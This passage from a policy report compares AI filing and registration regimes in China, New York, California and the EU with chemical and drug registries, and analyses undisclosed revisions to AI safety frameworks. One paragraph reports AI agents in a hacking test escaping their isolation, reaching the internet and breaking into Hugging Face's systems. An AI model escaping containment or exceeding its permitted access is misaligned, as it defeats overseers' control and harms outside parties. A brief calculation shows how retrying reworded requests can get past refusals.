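In practice, the test covers almost any AI service open to the public in China, including chatbots, image generators, programming interfaces and trial versions, whether the developer is Chinese or foreign. 崔 and colleagues warn companies not to assume that it covers only news and social media.

This trigger avoids one weakness of Western compute thresholds. DeepSeek's V3 model used too little computing power to reach the EU or American thresholds, but a public chatbot built on it must still go through the Chinese procedures. The trigger depends on a service's influence over the public, not on how capable the underlying model is, which shows that the rules are mainly for controlling that influence.

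### One chatbot's route to launch

Suppose a company in Guangdong trains an open model further on its own data and wants to offer the result as a public chatbot. Because it has altered the model, it must complete the full generative AI filing. If it had used a filed model unchanged, it could have registered the chatbot as an application instead.

The company first contacts the provincial CAC office, whose officials run a preliminary test with two or three of the company's product, compliance and algorithm staff present. The company receives the official forms only after it passes. Beijing's office also evaluates models on site before issuing the main form, so officials in both places see the product before most of the paperwork is prepared.

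The company then assesses its own data, model and safeguards against *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260, 2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee. The company must sample each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It also compiles a list of blocked keywords and three sets of test questions.

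| Item | Minimum amount | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each training-data source | A random sample, before and after collection | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data for each type | 98% acceptable |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000, updated weekly | None |
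| Questions that might produce harmful answers | 2,000, updated monthly; people and software each check answers to at least 1,000 | 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with 300 tested | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, with 300 tested | At most 5% refused |

The limit on refusals stops a company from passing by making its chatbot avoid sensitive subjects. The questions a general chatbot should answer include ones about China's political system, history, beliefs, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

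The 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass mark are in the main text of the standard, while the other numbers are in an appendix provided for reference. The whole standard is formally a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for filing. Provincial offices can set stricter requirements. The appendix suggests 100 keywords for each type of discrimination, but Guangdong's office asks for at least 200, according to 崔 and colleagues.

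The company submits an application form, its safety assessment, the service agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, the keyword list and the test questions. It also gives officials ten accounts with the safety filters on and ten with them off. The unfiltered accounts are probably the most useful part of the filing, because officials can use them to see whether the model itself behaves acceptably or whether the company is relying on a list of banned words.

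If the provincial office is not satisfied, the company has to revise its documents or adjust the model and try again. Once the office is satisfied, the file goes to the CAC in Beijing, which brings in experts, consults the industry and police authorities, and tests the model again. A company that fails at this stage has to restart the filing. If the company passes, the CAC issues a filing number, which the company displays in its product, and adds the service to a public list.

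App stores also check filings. In July 2026, the CAC announced that Huawei had added a dedicated review of generative AI filings to its store, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所. An unfiled chatbot could still run on a website, but it would have trouble reaching people through their phones.

### What the pass marks allow

A random sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to enforce a 90% pass mark. If the bank holds 2,000 questions and a model gives acceptable answers to only 88% of them, its chance of passing is about 0.4%.

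The overall average can, however, conceal a complete failure on one subject. The standard lists 31 types of risk, and for some of them the company needs only 50 questions in a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain, on average,

1,000 × 50 / 2,000 = 25

questions on such a risk. A model that failed all 25 and passed everything else would score 97.5%. Officials might notice the pattern if they looked at the results for each risk, but the standard sets no separate pass marks. For 14 of the 31 risks, the minimum is only 20 questions, or about ten in the sample.

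The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw answers, before any keyword filter or other safeguard, so users should see fewer bad answers than it allows. But the company writes the question bank for its self-assessment, and can fill it with questions its model handles well. Official testing should catch the worst cases, but it is hard to know how often it does, because outsiders can't see what officials ask or how they judge the answers.

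The standard's drafters included the companies Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies know which tests are practical, but they also have an interest in tests they can pass.

### How many services have filed

The CAC counted 748 completed generative AI filings by the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year. Local offices had registered another 435 applications, according to the CAC statement summarised in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 more filings and 46 more registrations in January and February 2026. Another 72 filings and 49 registrations followed in March and April, according to Digital Policy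 Alert, bringing total filings to 868 by the end of April. On 15 July, the CAC announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's.

Pi and colleagues' much larger count of 5,822 entries comes from the algorithm register. About 67% are for generative AI services and another 20% are for companies that supply generative technology to others. Most of these algorithms have therefore been through the online check, but the count does not show that officials have tested thousands of models.

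Even by the smaller number, the central office approved nearly two generative services per working day in 2025, not counting any it rejected. Provincial offices do the first round of testing, which presumably makes this pace possible.

### What the regulator gains

The registers give officials an overview of the industry. Pi and colleagues traced the surge in entries from mid-2023, almost all due to generative AI, using only the basic details that the CAC publishes. Officials have much more information and can also see where companies are concentrated. Beijing alone had more than 200 filed models by January 2026, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

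The register is less useful for predicting which company will matter. DeepSeek's first entry appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company released the model that made it famous. The entry showed that DeepSeek existed but not how capable its model was, because the published fields cover details such as the product's name, category and purpose.

The larger gain is probably the regulator's leverage before launch. A regulator that finds a problem after release may need to investigate, hold hearings or go to court while people continue to use the product. The CAC can withhold the filing number, so delay hurts the company rather than the public. In the formula for the share of dangerous models that a filing system catches, this should raise *a*, the share of recognised problems that the regulator gets fixed in time. Guangzhou's guide mentions adjusting a model's capabilities after a failed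 review. But the CAC's notices list only services that passed, so outsiders can't tell how often officials demand changes or whether those changes make the models safer.

Officials also receive information suited to the product. The algorithm filing system has seven self-assessment templates, which all require companies to explain how they reduce risks and protect users' rights. Companies with dispatch algorithms, which assign work to delivery riders, for example, must also evaluate the algorithm's decisions. Those with recommendation algorithms must explain how they keep content diverse, and providers of generative AI must describe their model and data security. By contrast, Britain's register of government algorithms uses one generic template for everything from simple rules to chatbots. Tailored questions should make filings more informative, with little extra work for the officials who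 read them.

The system has also been easy to extend. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, Carnegie Endowment, 2022) argued that even a crude registry would show officials what they didn't know and give them a structure for demanding more. That prediction has held up well. The CAC has since used the same system for generative AI and for rules on labelling AI-generated content. Draft rules on humanlike AI services again stressed registration, and the rules took effect in July 2026.

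### Finding services that never filed

To find evaders, the CAC's provincial offices search websites and app stores, take reports from the public and make platforms check their own products.

In 2025, according to 崔 and colleagues, officials in Jiangsu found 50 websites and 42 apps that offered AI-generated text, images or audio without a filing or registration, and told the operators to file by a deadline. The whole country had only several hundred filed services at the time, so finding 92 unfiled ones in one province suggests that coverage was far from complete. Many of the 92 may have been small tools built on someone else's model, so the share of powerful models that went unreviewed was probably much lower.

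Penalties become heavier when a company refuses to cooperate. Under the 2023 generative AI measures, officials can warn a company, publicly criticise it or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Other laws allow fines and, in extreme cases, prosecution. In Zhejiang, a face-swapping app was removed from app stores because its operator had launched it without a security assessment. Shanghai officials ordered several websites to remove generative features, then found on a second inspection that three had restored them without passing an assessment. These were the city's first penalty cases under the measures.

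National campaigns produce much larger numbers, but these are hard to interpret. The first phase of a 2025 campaign dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*. Shanghai officials took down about 2,700 AI agents as part of the campaign, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). Unregistered services were only one of six targets in Shanghai. Others included apps that digitally undress people and tools that clone faces or voices without permission.

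The CAC's next campaign, which began in April 2026, targeted failure to file, among other things. By July, the CAC had removed more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). It gave no separate figure for unfiled services. The campaigns are good evidence that officials look for violations and remove products, but they don't show what share of unfiled services officials find.

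### What officials can verify

Sheehan and Du examined the registry's user manual and concluded that algorithm filing apparently did not give the government direct access to companies' code, although some observers in 2022 believed it did. Companies had to name each dataset used to train the algorithm, give its source, and say whether the algorithm processed biometric or other personal information. They also had to upload the security self-assessment as a PDF, but nothing in the manual indicated that officials would receive the algorithm itself.

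Generative AI filing gives officials more access, because they can use the product and its programming interface. They can test how a chatbot answers and compare its behaviour with the filters on and off. But neither the Guangzhou guide nor 崔 and colleagues' guide lists the model's code or weights among what companies must hand over. Officials therefore can't inspect the model's internals for hidden behaviour, and would struggle to confirm that the version they tested is the one customers will use.

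Asking a chatbot questions also won't usually show whether a filing is right to claim that the company had permission to use its training data or that people reviewed every safety label. The standard describes how an assessor could check such claims, for example by sampling at least 1,000 items from the data the company collected itself and looking for records of their origin. That would require access to the company's internal records, and there is little public evidence on how often officials examine them.

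Sheehan and Du also doubted that the CAC had enough technical expertise. They cited a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to explain their algorithms to officials with metaphors and simplified language. That account is several years old, and the CAC has since brought outside experts into its reviews. But Pi and colleagues, writing in 2026, were still unsure whether the authorities could fully verify such detailed filings. They studied published documents rather than daily practice, so their doubt is reasonable but does not show that reviews are superficial.

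崔 and colleagues list insubstantial safety reports and false statements about data sources as common mistakes that can cause a filing to fail. This suggests that officials catch some of these problems, but it doesn't show how many they miss.

### Political content and catastrophic risk

The review mainly covers the content a model generates. Of the 31 risks in the standard, eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", for example by inciting subversion, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The remaining two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

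None of the 31 explicitly mentions chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, though an official could treat instructions for a bomb as promoting terrorism or as another kind of illegal content. The standard also requires companies to check for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret input can trigger) and to monitor for attacks on the model. But these measures mostly protect the service from outsiders, and a company could do all of this without learning whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

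The pass marks are also better suited to offensive content than to dangerous instructions. If a chatbot wrongly answers 5% of the questions that it should refuse, most users will rarely see a forbidden answer. Someone who wants help with a weapon can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 = 0.64.

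Real attempts are not independent, and some questions may never work, but a determined user can reword a question after each refusal. A test for this kind of danger would have to measure how well the model withstands persistent attempts and how much its answers would help.

The CAC pays some attention to such misuse. In its July 2026 announcement, it praised the developer MiniMax for detecting and blocking people who used its AI to write viruses and phishing software. In September 2025, the standards committee published a broader AI safety framework that discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is only guidance. Officials already have question banks, pass marks and access to unfiltered models, so they could add tests for dangerous capabilities without building a new system. They would need specialists to write the questions and judge the answers, and probably secure storage for both.

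Until they do, the share of filings that officials examine (*r*) can be close to 1 for public chatbots, while the share informative enough to reveal the danger (*q*) remains low for catastrophic risks. This matters more as Chinese models improve. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that performs close to the level of leading closed models overall. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the keyword lists and monitoring that officials review in a public service.

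The filing duty also doesn't cover internal models, because the 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. New York's large developers will have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, even if the summaries are vague. China's filing rules don't require this of a Chinese laboratory, even if the model it uses internally is far more capable than the chatbot that officials tested.

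## Whether regulators can read and use what they receive

How much of a registry a regulator can read depends on how many filings arrive, how long each takes to review, and how many reviewers it has. China's internet regulator can spread reviews across provincial offices, but regulators elsewhere rarely have as many staff.

### How much an office can read

The largest share of a year's filings that an office can examine is

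share = (R × H) / (F × h).

The office can read every filing and have time to spare if its available review hours exceed the hours the filings require. The available hours are the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each can spend on reviews in a year. The required hours are the number of filings multiplied by the hours one review takes.

The table compares two invented registries. In both, a review takes 40 hours and each reviewer has 1,500 hours a year.

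| | Thousands of filers | A dozen developers |
|---|---|---|
| Filings a year | 5,000 | 96 (eight per developer) |
| Hours needed | 200,000 | 3,840 |
| Reviewers | 20 | 3 |
| Hours available | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Share examined | 15% | 100%, with 660 hours left over |

The large office would need 134 reviewers to read everything it receives. The small office would need three, since a single reviewer could read only 39% of what it receives.

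The large office could also review 100% of its filings by spending six hours on each instead of 40, but its staff would miss any problem that takes longer to find. In the formula for the share of dangerous models that filing catches, *r* includes only examinations by a competent official, so hurried reading improves an office's statistics more than it improves *r*. A small registry could spend more time on each filing. At 200 hours per filing, 13 reviewers could handle all 96, and would have time to compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour if they had access to the model.

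### Checking a fifth of Europe's chemical dossiers

REACH originally required the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) to check at least 5% of dossiers for compliance. The European Commission raised the minimum to 20% in 2019. About a third of the dossiers ECHA had checked by then did not meet the requirements (European Commission, 2019). By the end of 2023, ECHA had checked 21% of full registrations, according to JD Supra. It concentrated on substances with volumes of 100 tonnes or more a year, and had checked 34% of those by the end of 2024, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*.

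The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) took 15 years to check a fifth of the dossiers because each check is slow. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 190 completed checks against a target of 200. Evaluation that year occupied the equivalent of 84 full-time staff and cost about €17 million. ECHA attributed the missed targets to changes in its teams' capacity and to IT problems.

In the same year, ECHA received 13,978 dossiers, including updates, and checked every one for completeness within the legal deadline. Only 37 staff worked on receiving and processing submissions. Checking that a dossier is complete evidently takes far less work than assessing the quality of its contents.

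These figures give a rough estimate of h for a serious scientific review. If the 84 staff had each worked 1,600 hours only on the 190 checks, each check would have taken about 700 hours. They also issued 208 final decisions on earlier checks, followed up another 180 and drafted 70 decisions on proposed tests, so the true figure is probably a few hundred hours. An AI regulator that budgets a week for each safety report may be planning a much shallower review than ECHA's.

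ECHA can reach 20% with so few checks because companies that register the same substance share their data. In 2023, it covered more than 1,750 registrations with 301 checks. An AI regulator could save time in the same way if hundreds of products ran on one model and their filings all relied on the same safety tests.

ECHA also looks briefly at many dossiers to decide which deserve a full check. In 2019, it agreed a plan with the European Commission to scrutinise all registrations by 2027, and it has since finished screening the high-tonnage dossiers, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*. In 2025, ECHA screened 119 substances that companies had newly registered above 100 tonnes, and found 18 that might need an official hazard classification or a restriction. This screening should raise *r* for dangerous substances well above the average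 for all dossiers, if their dossiers contain some sign of the danger. A company that files reassuring but poor data may never attract a full check.

Britain's experience supports the idea that a small registry is easier to oversee. Its chemicals regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), checked only 51 dossiers for new substances between 2021 and 2025, or about ten a year. Those 51 made up 44% of the dossiers in scope because companies had registered so few.

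### The queue at the EPA

ECHA can leave a dossier unread while the company sells the substance, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must make a formal finding on every new chemical before it can be sold. This has been required since the 2016 reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). EPA had previously made findings on only about 20% of new chemicals, so the change increased its workload about fivefold, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

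The agency has 90 days for each review. In the 2024 fiscal year, it received 192 valid notices and completed 216, so it was keeping up with new arrivals. The trouble was the queue it already had. In a steady queue, the average number of cases equals the yearly arrivals multiplied by the average time each case takes, in years. If every review took 90 days, the EPA would have about

192 × 90 / 365 = 47

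notices under review at once. On 1 April 2025, it had 427. At the 2024 rate, it would need about two years to clear them even if companies stopped filing.

The queue has grown slightly since. On 28 May 2026, the EPA had 453 new chemicals under review, of which 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) counts 571 submissions on 1 June, down from 584 in January. The larger figure seems to include exemption applications, such as those for chemicals made in small quantities.

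The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had already found this problem in 2023, when it reported that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time. In a January 2025 audit, the GAO said that a systematic process for managing performance could help the agency work faster. A report summarised in the National Law Review recommended that the EPA deal with frequent faults in the computer systems that hold companies' confidential information, and periodically review its staffing needs. The agency agreed, but had not finished the work by November 2025.

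The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, blames slow reviews on a programme whose funding and structure were not designed for its present workload. The Environmental Defense Fund replies that applicants account for most of the review time. The EPA's figures give each side some support. Of the 427 notices in April 2025, 291 were waiting for the agency and 136 for the company. But 80 of the 258 risk assessments the EPA completed in the previous six months were revisions, often prompted by new information. A poor first filing can therefore take up reviewers' time twice, and stricter rules on what companies must file at the start would let the same staff examine more cases.

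When the EPA misses its deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the chemical stays off the market. Companies therefore have a strong reason to complain, and their trade association publishes the number of late cases. Nobody has a similar reason to complain if New York's AI office leaves a developer's quarterly summary unread, because the developer can keep operating its models and the public cannot see the summary. An office that receives confidential filings but doesn't have to approve them should have to publish how many it has read, since outsiders have no other way to notice a backlog.

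### What a list of drug factories is good for

A registry with brief entries can still be useful if officials act on it. American law requires drug factories, including foreign ones that supply the United States, to register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every year. The registration identifies the factory and its location, and companies separately list the drugs they make there. The FDA uses the registry to decide where to send inspectors, who can check what the filings don't show, such as whether a factory is clean and keeps honest records.

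The FDA's list of foreign drug factories was badly wrong for years. In 2008, the GAO reported that about 3,000 foreign factories had registered for the previous year, while about 6,800 appeared to be shipping drugs to the United States, based on import records. Neither number was reliable, because one factory could appear in import records several times under slightly different names, and some registered factories shipped nothing to America. FDA officials thought some companies registered because foreign customers might mistake registration for the agency's endorsement.

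Such errors can be fatal. In 2008, the FDA received reports of dozens of deaths that might have been linked to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner that American hospitals were using. The active ingredient came from a factory in Changzhou, China. The FDA had approved the factory as a supplier without inspecting it, because officials had confused it with another one with a similar name. China's drug regulator had not inspected it either, because the company had registered there as a chemical producer.

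Even with a perfect list of factories, the FDA would have had too few inspectors. The GAO estimated in 2008 that the FDA was inspecting about 8% of foreign drug factories a year, and at that rate would need more than 13 years to visit each one once. The FDA inspected American factories about once every three years. Congress responded in 2012 by requiring a unique identifier for each factory and telling the FDA to choose which factories to inspect based on risk, both in the US and abroad.

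Foreign inspections increased, and the share of foreign factories that the FDA may never have inspected fell from almost two-thirds in 2010 to about a third by 2016. But the GAO reported in 2024 that the FDA had carried out 36% fewer drug inspections in the 2023 fiscal year than in 2019 and was struggling to keep experienced investigators. Better registration had helped the FDA choose which factories to inspect, but the FDA still needed investigators to inspect them.

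New York's AI register is similarly a list of whom to contact, but the state has no routine inspections for it to support. The list would be more useful if it covered individual models, or the data centres where developers train them, and if someone had the right to inspect what it listed.

### New York's two small teams

New York has divided the work between two new teams. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services, handles registration and receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks. Spangler reported in September that its first full-time hire was its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT will also publish yearly reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law.

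The attorney general's AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit will take developers to court. Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the attorney general's office, will lead the unit, which was still hiring in mid-November, according to EconoTimes. The unit will also investigate potential harms from AI (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). In September, the attorney general's office pointed tech workers to a portal for reporting dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. Tips from employees could be especially useful to a small team because they can show which of a developer's claims to check first.

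DIGIT may have less to read than its size suggests. Developers publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, so the main regular filing is the quarterly summary of internal risks. If a dozen developers register, they will send 48 of these a year, and one full-time reviewer could spend about 31 hours on each. That is plenty of time to read a summary and ask questions about it, but not enough to reproduce a developer's tests, and the law doesn't guarantee DIGIT access to the models. It also takes a specialist to judge whether a biological-weapons evaluation was any good, though a lawyer can tell whether a summary covers what the law requires.

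The state may give its regulators more power. StateScoop reports that the proposed second version of the act would require state-licensed audits and could limit the computing resources AI companies use.

### Emergency managers in California and Illinois

California directs filings to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to earthquakes and wildfires. The office must review developers' incident reports, and from 2027 it will publish a yearly anonymised summary. The state's attorney general may also pass on incident reports and reports from employees, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Illinois's emergency management agency administers that state's law in consultation with the attorney general, according to a later KPMG comparison.

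People disagree about whether California's law lets anyone verify what companies file. Ziosi and colleagues call the state's approach "trust but verify" and say it empowers government bodies to check companies' claims about risk. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law provides no systematic way to check these claims, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

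The critics read the current law more accurately. The attorney general can demand documents after opening an investigation, but no office has a routine right to inspect a developer's records or test its models. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and must decide early how to sort incident reports by urgency. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office is at least gaining some expertise.

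### Stronger powers in Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the AI Act. The office can demand a developer's technical documents. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the office suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model through a programming interface or the source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a model that seems dangerous.

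The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, although many worked on research, industrial policy and international cooperation rather than safety. The Commission also sought contractors that year, for about €9 million, to help assess risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If developers filed 40 model reports a year and each took 400 hours to examine properly, the work would take 16,000 hours, or 11 full-time reviewers. An office of this size could provide them if it made safety a priority, though it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries for the best-qualified reviewers.

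The table compares what each authority can do once a filing arrives.

| Authority | Receives | Can demand more documents | Can test the model | Can act against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, DIGIT | Registrations, incident reports, internal-risk summaries | By making new reporting rules | No guaranteed access | Fines for faulty registration or unpaid charges |
| New York, attorney general | Tips from workers and the public | In an investigation | No guaranteed access | Civil lawsuits |
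| California, Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, internal-risk summaries | No routine power | No guaranteed access | Leaves enforcement to the attorney general |
| Illinois, emergency management agency | Incident reports, internal-risk summaries | Audits from 2028 will provide more evidence | No guaranteed access | Works with the attorney general |
| EU, AI Office | Notifications, model reports, incident reports | Yes | Yes | The Commission can impose fines, restrictions or a recall |

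In the formula for catching dangerous models, the EU's powers should improve both *r* and *a* (the share of recognised problems that the regulator gets fixed in time). An official who doubts a test result can have someone repeat the test, and the Commission can order a remedy. But these powers are only a few months old, and officials may hesitate to order the recall of a popular model.

### Sharing confidential reports between states

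A small office can increase its capacity by sharing the reading with other offices. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential frontier safety reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators, and argues that this would need no new legislation.

Narayan is mainly concerned about unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an internal research model, with the usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident could affect people in every state, but most states have no law requiring a developer to tell them about it.

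State financial regulators, including New York's, already use a platform that fits Narayan's description, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, to license mortgage lenders, money transmitters and other financial companies. A company files through one system, and regulators in several states can see the information. Using something similar for AI would spare the states from building their own secure system, which could take years and might have the same kind of faults as the EPA's.

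A shared system could also save reviewers' time. New York, California and Illinois will often receive nearly identical documents from the same developers. If each state would otherwise read the same 48 summaries a year, dividing them would leave each with 16 and let it spend three times as long on each one. The states could also compare what a developer told each of them, and California could learn of an incident from New York's 72-hour report well before the 15-day deadline for reporting it to California.

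Confidentiality is the main difficulty. Federal law protects information that regulators share through the licensing system, but it was written for officials who oversee mortgages or financial services. DIGIT is part of a financial regulator, but California's and Illinois's emergency agencies are not, so it's unclear whether the protection would apply to them. The states might need a separate agreement, and each would have to make sure that its public-records law didn't expose another state's reports. Sharing reports with more agencies also makes a leak more likely, which matters if a report describes a weakness that someone could still exploit.

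States could also lose some of these reports to the federal government. California and Illinois, like New York, let developers meet certain duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). If a federal agency started collecting incident reports under such a standard, the states would need access to its system as well as to one another's.

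## Changes after filing, and what the public can see

Officials who read a filing learn what the developer knew, or chose to write, on the day it filed. The developer can change the product the next day. It might release a new version, or connect the same model to a web browser and a tool for running code, which can greatly extend what the model can do. It might also loosen a safety filter because users complained that it blocked harmless questions. A chemical company can make few such changes, so its dossier stays accurate for longer.

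AI developers also revise their promises. Anthropic published a new version of its main safety policy on 24 February 2026 and revised it four more times by 8 July, according to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026). An official still using the February text in July might have held the company to a promise it had since weakened.

### Deadlines for reporting a change

Companies in China have ten working days to report any change to the information they filed, according to Pi and colleagues. A company that stops offering a recommendation algorithm must cancel its filing within twenty working days, which should help prevent the dead entries that filled America's chemical inventory. The ten-day rule covers everything a company filed, so more detailed filings require more updates.

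California requires a large developer that materially modifies its safety framework to publish the new text, with a justification, within thirty days. The developer can therefore follow the new version for almost a month before the public sees it. Two of Anthropic's 2026 revisions came only 27 days after the previous version, and a company revising its framework that quickly could lawfully publish one version after adopting the next.

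The EU's Code of Practice has a shorter deadline and requires more. Signatories must give the AI Office each update within five business days, along with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

British public bodies have to update their entries in the government's algorithm register after any "substantive" change. Examples in the official guidance include moving a pilot into full use and training the tool on new data. But each organisation decides what is substantive, and the guidance sets no specific deadline for updates and no explicit penalty for missing them.

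| Regime | What triggers an update | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, algorithm and AI filings | Any change to the filed information | Ten working days | Internet regulator |
| California, safety framework | A material modification | Thirty days | The public |
| EU Code of Practice, safety framework | Any update | Five business days | AI Office |
| UK, algorithm register | A change the organisation considers substantive | None | The public |
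| New York, registration form | A material change to the reported details, or a new owner for the model | None in days; renewal every two years | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

China's written rules set the broadest duty to report changes, but Pi and colleagues studied published rules, so they could not observe how many companies report on time.

### Revisions that companies did not announce

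Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much readers can learn about a revised safety framework from the company's own account of the revision. The study covers the twelve developers that had published a framework. Seven had released at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, including newly added ones.

A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, in terms as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it added or removed a commitment, or if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the duty was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Rewording alone did not count.

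Zhu then checked each material change against the company's changelog, announcement or other account. If a reader of the account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction, the change was announced. If the account mentioned the subject but not what had happened to it, the change was partly announced. If the account did not mention it even in general terms, the change was silent. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify, and it has two versions:

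strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as omissions, is therefore (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out entirely, is 118 / 392 = 30%.

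The other four pairs came from xAI, which published no account of any revision. Zhu left these pairs out of both rates. They contained 88 material changes, and counting those as undisclosed would raise the strict rate to 71%.

| Revision | Material changes | Words in the company's account | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 4,710 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 14,274 | 67% | 31% |
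| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 1,971 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 863 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 358 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 1,353 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 291 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 2,139 | 71% | 25% |

Longer explanations were not much more complete. In its account of version 3.0, Anthropic wrote over 14,000 words and explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind disclosed the largest share of its changes, with six bullet points and 358 words.

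Some of the undisclosed changes matter for safety. An earlier Google DeepMind framework set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020–2024. The next version removed the figure and compared progress only with "historical rates", while the company said in its announcement that it had sharpened its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The next version of its framework kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this. Meta made a bigger change but disclosed it, stating in its changelog that the response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

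Three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted, the share falls to about 48%. The study therefore shows that companies often loosened earlier promises while making new ones, but not that the frameworks became weaker overall.

Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, they did not disclose 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but are vaguer about the ones that weaken a commitment.

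### How far to trust the figures

Language models did much of the coding. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round and ran all the reliability checks. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Using Claude is a little awkward because Anthropic's own frameworks account for 165 of the 392 changes, although the company's rates are close to the average.

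The coders mostly agreed on which changes were material, but not on which ones a company had announced. Zhu had two other Claude models code a sample of fifty commitments and measured their agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On whether changes were announced, partly announced or silent, the models scored 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

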